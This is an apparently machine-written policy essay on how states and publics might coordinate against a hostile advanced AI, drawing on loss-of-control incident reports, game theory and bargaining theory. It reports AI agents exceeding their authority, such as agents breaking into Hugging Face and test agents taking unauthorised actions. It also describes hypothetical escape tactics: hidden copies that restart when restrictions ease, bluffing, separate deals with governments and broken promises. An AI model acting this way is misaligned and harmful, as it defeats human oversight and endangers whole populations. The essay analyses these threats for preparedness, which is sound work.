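# Coordination among states and publics on a shared response to a hostile advanced AI

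## What a shared response to a hostile AI would involve

A hostile AI is an advanced AI system that pursues goals against human interests and resists attempts to stop it. If the company that built such a system could no longer switch it off, governments would have to decide what to do. The system could run on computers in many countries at once, so a government acting alone might reach only some of them. In a shared response, several states would take a common position, which could be to contain the AI, attack it, or bargain with it. No such crisis has happened. Thinking about it comes partly from older work on war and common defence, and partly from a small literature, mostly published since 2025, on what to do once an AI has escaped human oversight.

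### Hostile AI and loss of control

The definition of a hostile AI leaves out motive, because a system can do harm without malice and the affected states face much the same problem either way. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's explanation, reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, was that the agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity test.

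"Loss of control" is a broader term than "hostile AI". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies it to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The 2026 International AI Safety Report counts only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses this stricter definition and divides the extremely costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. Accidental loss of control might come from many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene, and automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market may be enough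 to end it. Adversarial loss of control, which includes the case of a hostile AI, involves a system that works against the people trying to stop it and adapts to what they do.

A shared response also depends on who, if anyone, directed the AI. If a state is using it as a weapon, others can threaten, sanction or talk to that state's government, which may be able to call the system off. If the AI is acting without any human's direction, there is no such government to deal with. Official guidelines in the United States now make a similar distinction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidelines from three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident by an agent's significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. Actions count as instructed if an outsider caused them by hiding commands in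 text that the agent reads or by planting a backdoor in the model, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Real events may not fit either case neatly. An intelligence service could release an agent onto a rival's networks and the agent could go well beyond its orders, or investigators could be unable to tell for weeks what was behind an attack. These mixed or uncertain cases may be the hardest to handle, because the two clear cases call for different responses. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a crisis exercise four times in which players advised the US president during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If one team of advisers splits in this way, governments that already distrust each other will probably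 find it at least as hard to agree.

### Contain, attack or bargain

Containment means stopping the AI from spreading and acting, without necessarily destroying it. Gruetzemacher would do this by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that an AI needs to operate. He grades the measures by how much harm they would cause. At the lowest grade, a developer isolates a system inside a single facility. The middle grade involves restricting networks and shutting down clusters of computers. The highest involves shutting down power and production across whole countries, which he expects would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. For containment to work, states would have to impose matching restrictions at about the same time and keep them in place until all were satisfied that the threat was gone.

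Keeping the restrictions in place until the AI is eliminated would be demanding. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting them sooner would put everybody back where they started. He imagines an AI that hides copies of itself on ordinary consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are easing and then restarts the AI. If one state reconnected early, out of hardship or impatience, it could waste the sacrifices of the others.

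Attack, or forced shutdown, aims to destroy the AI or the machines it runs on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined options that the United States might carry out alone, including detonating nuclear warheads in space to burn out electronics below. A single warhead would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take some 150 detonations, and ordinary building materials might still protect much of the equipment. The operation would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer also considered "hunter/killer" AI, software that would pursue the rogue system from machine to machine, and judged it more promising but speculative. An attack would work only if states warned one another, believed the warnings, and permitted operations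 on their own territory and networks.

Bargaining means offering the AI something in return for restraint. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein notes that most conflicts do not end in war, because fighting destroys resources that the two sides could have divided. But he argues that a conflict between AI and humanity would be relatively likely to end in war, because the two sides would struggle to judge each other's strength and trust each other's promises. For a bargain to work, states would have to make one offer and keep to it, so that the AI could not get better terms in a separate deal with one of them.

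The emergency-planning literature covers bargaining much less than force. Vermeer leaves attempts to deter, coerce or persuade an AI outside his scope, though he calls them likely critical to any overall strategy. Gruetzemacher's plan moves straight from containment to neutralisation. Still, the choice between force and bargaining can't be left to each state, since a state that bombs a data centre while its neighbour is negotiating with the AI will probably wreck the negotiation.

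### Who would have to agree

A shared response would start with the state that hosts the AI's developer, because that state has legal power over the firm and the quickest access to its engineers and records. It would also face the most embarrassment. At present the host is most likely to be the United States or China, and both have begun to plan for AI emergencies at home. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

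A shared response would also need the states with large data centres and network hubs on their soil. Vermeer's study of an internet shutdown shows how widely control is spread. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Shutting down these servers might inconvenience people more than it would the AI, because a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Most of the companies that carry the internet's long-distance traffic are probably based outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the exchange points where networks meet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement.

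States with neither developers nor major hubs matter too, because copies of the AI could run there and their people would suffer from both the AI and the response to it. These states have had little say so far. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, cites research finding that countries outside the dominant powers are often marginal when others set the agenda for AI governance.

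Firms would hold much of the information and control many of the systems that might have to be shut down. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out of its limits. Players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues likewise noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, and that the government would depend on network owners to learn what the AI was doing. Publics would have to obey a shutdown and live with its effects, and in democracies they could vote out whoever ordered it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises two questions that no institution has clearly answered: who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public once false messages fill people's feeds?

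All these parties might agree that the AI is dangerous and still want different things, because a response would harm some of them much more than others. Suppose states decide to disconnect the undersea cables, which carry more than 99 per cent of internet traffic between continents. Connections inside each country would still work. A large country with its own data centres would lose foreign trade and a good deal of convenience, but its hospitals and banks could still exchange data. A small island state whose payment systems and medical records sit on servers abroad could lose access to both within the hour, even though a company in the large country may well have built the AI.

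Gruetzemacher suggests using a containment measure only once the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage the measure would cause. This seems sensible for the world as a whole, but if each country applied the rule to itself, the threshold would differ between countries, so the island would want to wait while the continental power was ready to act. Governments don't share any other threshold they could use instead. Somani and colleagues found no clear standard for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

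### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In its terms, safety from a hostile AI would be a public good, because no country can be kept from enjoying it and one country's safety uses up none of another's. Countries have an incentive to free-ride on a public good, which means enjoying it while leaving others to provide it. When each party follows its own interest and the result is worse for all of them, they have a collective action problem.

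An example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises. Two states, A and B, must each decide whether to shut down their networks. A state that shuts down loses 6. In the first version, each shutdown makes both states safer, a benefit worth 4 to each. In the second version, the AI survives wherever a network stays open, so one shutdown achieves nothing, but two together are worth 8 to each state. The table gives the net result for A, then for B.

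| | Both shut down | Only A shuts down | Neither shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shutdown helps by itself | 2, 2 | −2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Shutdown works only if both join | 2, 2 | −6, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first version, A does better by staying connected whatever B does. If B shuts down, A gets 4 instead of 2, and if B stays connected, A gets 0 instead of −2. B reasons the same way, so both stay connected and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had shut down. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone, even if another combination would be better for everyone.

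The second version is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both shut down and one where neither does. If A puts the chance of B's joining at *p*, then shutting down is worth 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) to A, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds three quarters. A state could therefore want joint action, think its rival would probably join, and still hold back.

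The two versions need different remedies. Better communication and inspection could solve the assurance game by raising *p*. They would do little in the first version, where A already knows what B will do and stays connected regardless. There, the states need payments, penalties or a long-run relationship to deter free-riding.

Which version a real crisis would resemble probably depends on how far the AI has spread by the time states act. Gruetzemacher argues that no single nation could manage an AI widely spread across borders without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, which points towards the assurance game. But Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. If so, even a partial effort would help, and states would again be tempted to leave it to others.

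### Would coordination matter against a far stronger AI?

Some people think agreement among governments would make no difference against an AI vastly more capable than humanity, because the AI would foresee any plan they made. Gruetzemacher attributes the scarcity of work on emergency response to the assumption that such an incident is unmanageable, and he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for that assumption. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has raised the worry by asking AI developers how people can retain power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

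Goldstein concedes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to an AI that could crush people as easily as people step on ant-hills. Systems much weaker than people pose little risk. He focuses on the wide range in between, where an AI can mount cyberattacks, drone attacks or biological terrorism but would still suffer serious losses by fighting. If an AI is about as powerful as a state, it matters a great deal whether it faces one government or fifty acting together.

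This reply seems right, though Goldstein's own analysis limits it. He expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, so the middle range could be short. He also stresses how hard those capabilities are to measure. Governments in a crisis would probably not know whether the AI could still be beaten, and if they gave up because it might be unbeatable, they would also give up in cases where they could have won.

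Gruetzemacher instead proposes using physical limits that no amount of intelligence can get round. For example, power stations could keep manual shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass, and robots could stop working unless hardware under human control renewed their permission. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* observes that if such defences succeeded, they would also protect against a rogue state or a single company that used an obedient AI to seize power. They would still require coordination. Many would have limited effect unless countries adopted them widely, so countries would have to agree on them before an emergency gave them an urgent reason to do so.

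### The state of the evidence

Nobody has observed states respond together to a hostile AI. The closest cases are the incidents of 2026, which were limited. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. *Signals in the Noise* sets out a scale that runs from deviation, which is harmful but easy to contain, through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control, which is permanent. The test incidents belong at or below the bottom of that scale. Russell calls some of the year's other events, including the Hugging Face break-in, significant losses of control, a description that arguably fits RAND's broad definition.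 Still, no known incident required one state to ask another to switch off its networks.

All the evidence on whether states and publics would coordinate against a hostile AI is indirect. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about the parties' interests, and those assumptions may be wrong. Participants in laboratory games play for modest sums, and players in crisis exercises do not have to live with their decisions. Survey respondents are guessing about a situation they have never been in. Treaties and incident channels (agreed lines for warning another government of a serious AI incident) show what states have promised, but states may act differently under attack.

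Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that a crisis could create a brief opportunity for cooperation that now looks impossible. It cites the Chernobyl disaster, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, each of which led to new rules or stronger institutions. Those reforms came after the damage, whereas states facing a hostile AI would have to agree while the damage was still going on, and the AI might be trying to prevent agreement.

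## Theory: who bears the cost of defence and who free-rides

Governments that agreed on the need to contain a hostile AI would still have to decide who pays. Some would lose more trade than others by disconnecting, a few would have to build the defensive software, and each would be better off if the others did the work. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in military alliances, and several recent papers apply similar models to the race between the United States and China to build advanced AI. None of these models describes a fight against a hostile AI, but they help distinguish tasks on which states would free-ride from tasks that would fail for other reasons.

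### Group size and alliances

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups struggle to provide public goods. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) summarises his reasoning that when a group is very large and each member's share of the benefit is very small, usually no member has a reason to pay for any of the good voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and unions demand compulsory membership. Members of a small group may make real sacrifices, but they tend to provide less than would be best for the group.

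Suppose a defensive measure costs 1 and brings benefits worth 3, which the members of a group divide equally. In a group of two, each gets 1.5, so either would gain by paying for the whole measure. In a group of ten, each gets 0.3, so nobody would pay.

This arithmetic depends on the members dividing a fixed benefit. Safety from a hostile AI doesn't shrink as more countries share it, so the number of states matters less than whether one state, or a few that can easily bargain with each other, would gain enough to cover the cost.

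Olson and Zeckhauser built a model of an alliance in which each country decides how much to spend on defence, given what its allies spend. Their two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, pay the same price for defence but value it differently. In an example with invented numbers, a unit of defence costs 4. Big Atlantis values the next unit at 12 minus the number of units the two countries already have, and Little Atlantis, which is half the size, values it half as much. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy 8 units and Little Atlantis 4. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys 8. Little Atlantis then values another unit at 2 and buys none, so it gets a third of the benefit and pays nothing.

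The alliance also ends up with too little defence. At 8 units, the two countries together value the next one at 4 + 2 = 6, which is more than it costs, but neither will buy it. In general, each country stops buying when the next unit is worth no more to it than the price, but the group would do best to continue until that is true of the unit's combined value to all members. Olson and Zeckhauser show that the split is less lopsided once defence spending takes a noticeable share of a country's income, though the larger country still pays more than its share.

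Olson and Zeckhauser tested whether NATO members with larger economies spent a larger share of national product on defence. Across fourteen members in 1964, the rank correlation between the two was 0.49, which is statistically significant but moderate; in 1960 it was 0.635. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, the second-highest share. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that the forces Portugal raised to suppress the independence movement in Angola served a purely national purpose but may also have strengthened NATO. Private benefits of this kind reduce free-riding, so allies who distrust each other may be better armed than allies who don't.

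If the model applies to a hostile AI, the state with the most to lose would do the most, and others would rely on it. That state would also struggle to make the others contribute more. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that the United States could not credibly threaten to disarm to get more from its allies, because the Soviet Union would have taken advantage before the threat had any effect. A threat to leave a free-rider undefended against an AI would be similarly weak, because an AI that captured the free-rider's computers would become more dangerous to everyone.

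One exception that may matter here is that countries in all-out war, or ones that feel exceptionally insecure, may keep up their own effort even as their allies do more. Britain did this from 1941 to 1944 while the United States mobilised. States that a hostile AI was already attacking might do the same, but states it had so far left alone would have less reason to. Olson and Zeckhauser found no such exception to their other result, that the allies together provide too little.

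### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The alliance model assumes that protection is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways, and the economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods in a similar way in *Why cooperate?*. Here, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the efforts of ten states, and *X* is the protection they all get.

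| Type of good | Protection | Barrett's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀ | Aggregate efforts |
| Weakest link | *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*₁₀) | Weakest links |
| Best shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*₁₀) | Single best efforts |

Suppose ten states share a defence that depends on the sum of their efforts. Each unit of effort takes 1 from the state that provides it and gives 0.3 to every state, including the provider. The unit is worth 3 in total, but its provider loses 0.7 overall, so no state provides any, whatever the others do. If all ten provided one unit, each would be 2 better off than if none did. If one state held out, it would gain 2.7, while the nine contributors would gain 1.7 each.

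In the weakest-link case, suppose each state's payoff is twice the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If all ten states make an effort of 6, each gets 12 − 6 = 6. A state that raised its effort to 7 would get only 5, because the lowest effort would still be 6. Cutting its effort to 5 would also leave it with 5, because the lowest effort would fall. The same reasoning applies at every other common level, including zero, so each is an equilibrium. No state gains by free-riding, but the group can still end up doing nothing because each state expects the others to do nothing.

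In this case, full compliance becomes much less likely as the number of states grows. If each state independently complies with probability 0.95, the chance that all comply is about 0.60 for ten states and 0.21 for thirty. If a state must choose between an effort of 10 and none, and making the effort gains it 10 when all the others do the same but loses it 10 when even one does nothing, it should join only if the chance that all the others comply is above one half. With partners who are each 95% reliable, that chance is 0.63 for nine partners, so the state should join, but 0.23 for twenty-nine, so it should stay out.

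These figures apply if each state's compliance is independent of the others'. If states tend to comply or fail together, perhaps because they all rely on the same inspectors, the chances improve, reaching 0.95 if they always do so.

In the best-shot case, suppose that software for hunting down the AI costs 5 to build, and that one state would gain 8 from it while the other nine would gain 2 each. The first state builds it alone and comes out 3 ahead, while the others get their 2 for free, which may be unfair. If all ten states gained only 2, none would build it, even though it would be worth 20 in total.

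Having more states able to build a defence doesn't by itself make the defence more likely. Suppose two states would each gain 8 from a defence that costs 5, and each would prefer the other to pay. If they can't communicate and neither is the obvious one to act, there is an equilibrium in which each pays with probability 3/8. A state that pays is sure of a net gain of 3, and a state that waits has a 3/8 chance of gaining 8, which is also worth 3. Both wait in 39 per cent of cases. With ten such states, the chance that nobody pays rises to 59 per cent. Governments do communicate, so these figures probably overstate the risk.

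Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be least in weakest-link games and greatest in best-shot games, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But their players moved in turn, which probably made coordination easier than it would be for governments acting at the same time. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied a weakest-link good whose contributors each know only their own costs. They found several equilibria, and even the best was inefficient. Governments would be in much the same position, since none could see the true cost of a shutdown to another.

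### Sorting the tasks of a response

Responding to a hostile AI would involve different kinds of tasks, and states could agree on the danger but disagree about which kind of task they faced.

| Task | Closest type | Other plausible types |
|---|---|---|
| Closing computing power to the AI | Weakest link | Sum |
| Building defensive tools | Best shot | Sum; weakest link when states deploy them |
| Sharing detection data | Sum | Best shot; weakest link |
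| Hardening networks | Sum, with large private benefits | Weakest link |

Denying the AI computing power is a weakest-link task if the AI can survive in one country and spread again from there. If its power depends mainly on how many machines it controls, each state that cuts it off weakens it, and the result is closer to the sum of the states' efforts. Both could be true in the same crisis. If nine states out of ten cut the AI off, they might greatly reduce the damage it could do that month and still fail to get rid of it.

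States that wrongly treat the task as a weakest-link problem will give up as soon as one country refuses, even though the remaining closures would have helped. If they wrongly treat it as a sum of national efforts, they will put their populations through a long partial shutdown, after which the AI returns. Early on, before anyone knows how well the AI can hide, the first mistake looks worse to me, because a partial closure at least gives states more time.

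Developing defensive software is the clearest best-shot task, because one good program can be enough and is easy to copy. But a program that can pursue an AI through any network could also spy on that network, so other governments might refuse to let it in. If the program must run everywhere to work, deploying it becomes a weakest-link task. Several states may also have reason to build different tools, in case the AI learns to defeat one of them, which makes development more like a sum of their efforts.

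Detection data is harder to classify. Reports from many countries would give a fuller picture, but a single captured copy of the AI's code might be more useful than all of them. Later, when states wanted to confirm that no copies remained, one country's failure to report could leave everyone uncertain. Sharing also has a drawback for the government that reports an intrusion, because it reveals where its systems are weak and perhaps how its intelligence services found out.

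Countries should free-ride least on network hardening, because a country that secures its own power grid gets much of the benefit itself, as Portugal did from its army. The weakest-link problem arises where countries share systems, such as a payments network that an AI could enter through the least careful member.

None of these types covers an effort that other states would rather prevent. For example, the nuclear detonations in space that Vermeer considered could destroy electronics in countries that never agreed to them. Barrett devotes a separate chapter to "mutual restraint", or agreement on what states ought not to do. States responding to a hostile AI would need some of this too.

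### Rivals, unequal exposure and the AI race

So far each state has cared only about its own result, but rivals also care about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with each other. In the earlier example, a shutdown works only if both states, A and B, join. Each state gets 2 from a joint shutdown, loses 6 if it shuts down alone, and gets 0 if it stays connected. If A subtracts a fraction *k* of B's result from its own, a joint shutdown is worth 2 − 2*k* to A. Staying connected while B shuts down is worth 6*k* to A, because B loses 6. A therefore prefers to let B shut down alone when *k* exceeds a quarter.

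If B thinks the same way, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state stays connected whatever the other does and better communication alone won't help. Modest rivalry is enough to cause this. At *k* = 0.3, both states still prefer a joint shutdown to none.

Unequal exposure to the AI can help or hurt collective defence, depending on the task. In the ten-state sum example, a more exposed state that gained 1.2 from each unit instead of 0.3 would provide defence alone, and the others would benefit. But in the weakest-link example, a less exposed state that got only 0.8 times the lowest effort, instead of twice, would lose 0.2 on every unit and choose zero, which would reduce everyone else's protection to zero.

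The United States and China would each also worry that the other would use the emergency to pull ahead in AI. A RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch up. A government that believed this could happen would fear that even a short shutdown of its data centres could leave it permanently behind, unless it could see that its rival's were off too.

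A similar choice appears in models of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*, which could come from misuse, loss of control or war.

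If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country can raise its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* by accelerating. This brings a gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. When the gain exceeds the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains one too.

With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 30, a country does better to hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above two thirds (20 divided by 30). If it is 60, the chance need only be above one third. A higher shared cost lowers the trust that each side needs, but in this model it never removes the need for trust. The model assumes that one accelerating country brings the full cost on both, so a country whose rival is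 accelerating loses nothing more by accelerating too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about superintelligence, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a state thinks the catastrophe bad enough compared with the prize, it prefers to pause even while its rival races. Which result applies to a hostile AI depends on how the states' efforts combine. A frightened enough government would close its own data centres alone if that reduced the danger while its rival's stayed open, but not if the AI could run just as well on the rival's machines.

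Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses from a position of strength while the laggard races to catch up, and they find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level. Their evidence that a pause is becoming more plausible is mostly expert statements and opinion polls, which show growing concern among researchers and the public. The decision makers in their model, however, are governments.

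Other papers reach different equilibria by assuming different payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns a payoff of 5 to each side if neither races, 3 to a side that races alone and 0 to the side left behind, which produces an assurance game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which both sides race although each expects to lose overall, because coming second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. Nobody has measured how governments value these outcomes, so choosing between the models is largely a matter of judgement.

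*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), adds the option of sabotage. In its first game, cooperation between the United States and China would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsen this outcome. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root includes cumulative risks to both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

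A hostile AI at large would make those risks much harder to dismiss, which should push rivals towards cooperation if they agree on what they are facing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, but a government that suspected its rival of releasing the AI would assess them differently.

### Side payments, small coalitions and conditional promises

States could pay reluctant partners to join. In the weakest-link example with one unexposed state, that state loses 0.2 on each unit of effort while each of the other nine gains 1, so any one of the nine could cover the loss and still profit. In the sum example, a provider needs 0.7 to break even on a unit. No single state would pay 0.7 to gain 0.3, but three states could split the payment at about 0.23 each, which is less than each would gain. Paying others is therefore also a public good, but a smaller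 group can provide it.

Payments also give states a reason to exaggerate their reluctance. A government that expects compensation for closing its data centres may keep them open until it is offered more, and other states can't easily check how much closure would cost it. They might also have to bid against the AI if it offered the same government a separate deal.

A small coalition avoids some of this. In the sum example, if *k* states each provide a unit, every member gets 0.3*k* − 1, which turns positive at four members. Suppose the members keep providing only as long as they gain from it as a group. A coalition of four then holds together, because if one member left, the other three would stop and its benefit would fall from 0.2 to 0. A coalition of five would break up, because a member that left could count on the other four to continue and would go from 0.5 to 1.2. The stable coalition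 produces a total net benefit of 8 for the ten states, compared with 20 if all took part.

Four reliable states could do much useful work on defensive tools and detection. If each complies with probability 0.95, all four will comply with probability 0.81. They could not complete a weakest-link task unless they controlled nearly all the computers on which the AI could run. Because advanced data centres are concentrated, it is less far-fetched that four states could complete such a task than that they could eradicate a disease, but an AI able to run on ordinary machines would escape them.

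States can reduce free-riding more directly by making their own effort conditional on that of others. Thomas Schelling, whose proposal Olson and Zeckhauser discuss, suggested fixing each ally's share of the bill and leaving the total open. If each of the ten states pays a tenth of every unit, a unit costs each of them 0.1 and still brings each 0.3, so all of them want more. NATO already paid for its common depots and pipelines in fixed shares. Smaller members paid a higher proportion of their national income for these than large ones did, the reverse of the pattern for defence as a whole. The rank correlation between a member's size and the proportion it paid was −0.54. Relative to income, Norway contributed about seven times as much as the United States. However, the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries, so cost-sharing can't fully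 explain the difference.

States could also sign a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign. If all ten states in the sum example must sign, a state gains nothing by refusing, because one refusal cancels the arrangement. But requiring all ten brings back the reliability problem, since if each state complies with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten comply is only about 0.60. If eight are enough, the chance of success rises to about 0.99, but two states can then free-ride, and the states may quarrel over which two. The lower threshold doesn't help if the task is a weakest link. Experimenters have tested such thresholds with groups playing for money.

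Over a longer period, states could threaten to stop cooperating with any state that cheats. Barrett (1999) notes that states in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with no central authority fail to achieve their common interest, but repetition can change this. In the sum example, each state gets 2 per round by cooperating, while a state that cheats gets 2.7 once and then nothing, because the others stop cooperating. Cooperating is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least 0.26. If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, that chance must be at least 0.64. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and that punishment depends on detecting cheating.

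In an emergency, the threat to stop the defence if a state cheats would be weaker. States might expect the crisis to end within weeks, and carrying out the threat would expose the punishers to the AI as well. Penalties in other areas, such as trade sanctions, would be more believable because states could impose them without weakening their defences. States could also divide a shutdown into small steps, each conditional on the last, so that no government had to risk much on a rival's promise. But this would take time, during which the AI could spread to new machines.

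## Theory: bargaining when the AI can make separate offers to states

In models of free-riding, the threat is passive, and states only have to settle who will pay to keep it out. A hostile AI could also make offers. It might promise one government a cure for a disease, or exemption from its attacks, and ask only that the government keep its data centres running. This would be a separate deal, meaning an agreement that one state, firm or group makes with the AI on its own. The theory of bargaining in war helps explain when an AI and its opponents could reach a settlement, but it mostly treats each side as a single decision-maker. Economic work on contracts helps with cases where one side consists of many decision-makers.

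### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars happen when both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring them losses. Whatever the outcome, both would have been better off reaching it without fighting, so an explanation of war has to show what stopped them from agreeing in advance. Showing that a leader expected to gain from war, or that no world government existed to forbid it, isn't enough.

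Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 and leave 80 for the winner. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. If one side instead has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 72 and its opponent 8. The stronger side will demand more, but a peaceful division still leaves 20 to share beyond what the two could expect from fighting. A weaker side gets worse terms, but weakness alone doesn't rule out a deal.

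Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational sides might still fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side's promise isn't believable because that side will later have reason to break it. A third possible reason is that some goods can't be divided. Fearon thought this was logically possible but less convincing, because the sides can usually add payments or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is also a commitment problem, because the sides could draw lots for the good if each trusted the other to accept losing.

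*War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The bargaining model is better for identifying what makes war more likely than for predicting particular wars.

### Disagreement about who would win

In the example with even odds, suppose the AI puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent. It will expect 64 from fighting and accept no less in a deal. People who still think the odds are even will accept no less than 40. Together they want 104, but there is only 100 to divide. With these costs of war, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent.

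Goldstein doubts, for several reasons, that AI and humanity could judge each other's strength. There is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. Neither side would have a record of similar wars, and weapons that work on people may not work on software. He accepts that this difficulty alone needn't make the two sides disagree, because both could be equally unsure. But they may analyse the same data differently, and many people may assume that a machine could never win. People who were certain of victory would demand at least 80, so they could reach a deal only with an AI that put its own chance of winning at a quarter or less.

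Talking might not correct these errors, because proving a capability can weaken it. An AI could show that it was able to shut down a power grid by revealing the flaw it would use, but engineers would then repair the flaw. A government that showed how well it could trace the AI's copies would help the AI hide them. Both sides therefore have reason to keep their best evidence secret and to bluff.

If the AI deals with many governments, it can also show each one different evidence. It could make a frightened government more frightened while appearing harmless to a confident one. The most pessimistic government would accept the worst terms, and the AI might need only a few governments to accept.

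### Promises that a stronger AI would break

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. Suppose 100 is at stake this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both amounts and destroy a fifth of the total, leaving 160 for the winner. The AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance next year.

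People can expect 144 if they fight now. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 this year, and next year the AI could hold them down to 8, which is all they could then expect from fighting. Peace is worth at most 108 to them, so they fight.

Both sides could do better than by fighting now if the AI promised to leave people 50 next year. People could get 150 from peace, and the AI would get 50 instead of the 16 it can expect from a war now. But by next year the AI could expect 72 from fighting, so it would have reason to break its promise, and people can foresee this.

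The speed of the change matters. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 30 to 70 per cent, fighting now would be worth 112 to people, while peace could be worth up to 124. Goldstein cites earlier work finding that rational sides may be able to reach a bargain when power shifts gradually. He worries more about the sudden jumps he expects in AI capabilities, including any from AI improving itself.

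Some deals would themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. An AI that accepted one would become weaker, and so less able to insist on the rest of the bargain. A separate deal in which a state gave the AI computing power would instead strengthen the AI against every other state, and eventually against the state that made the deal.

### Keeping a war limited

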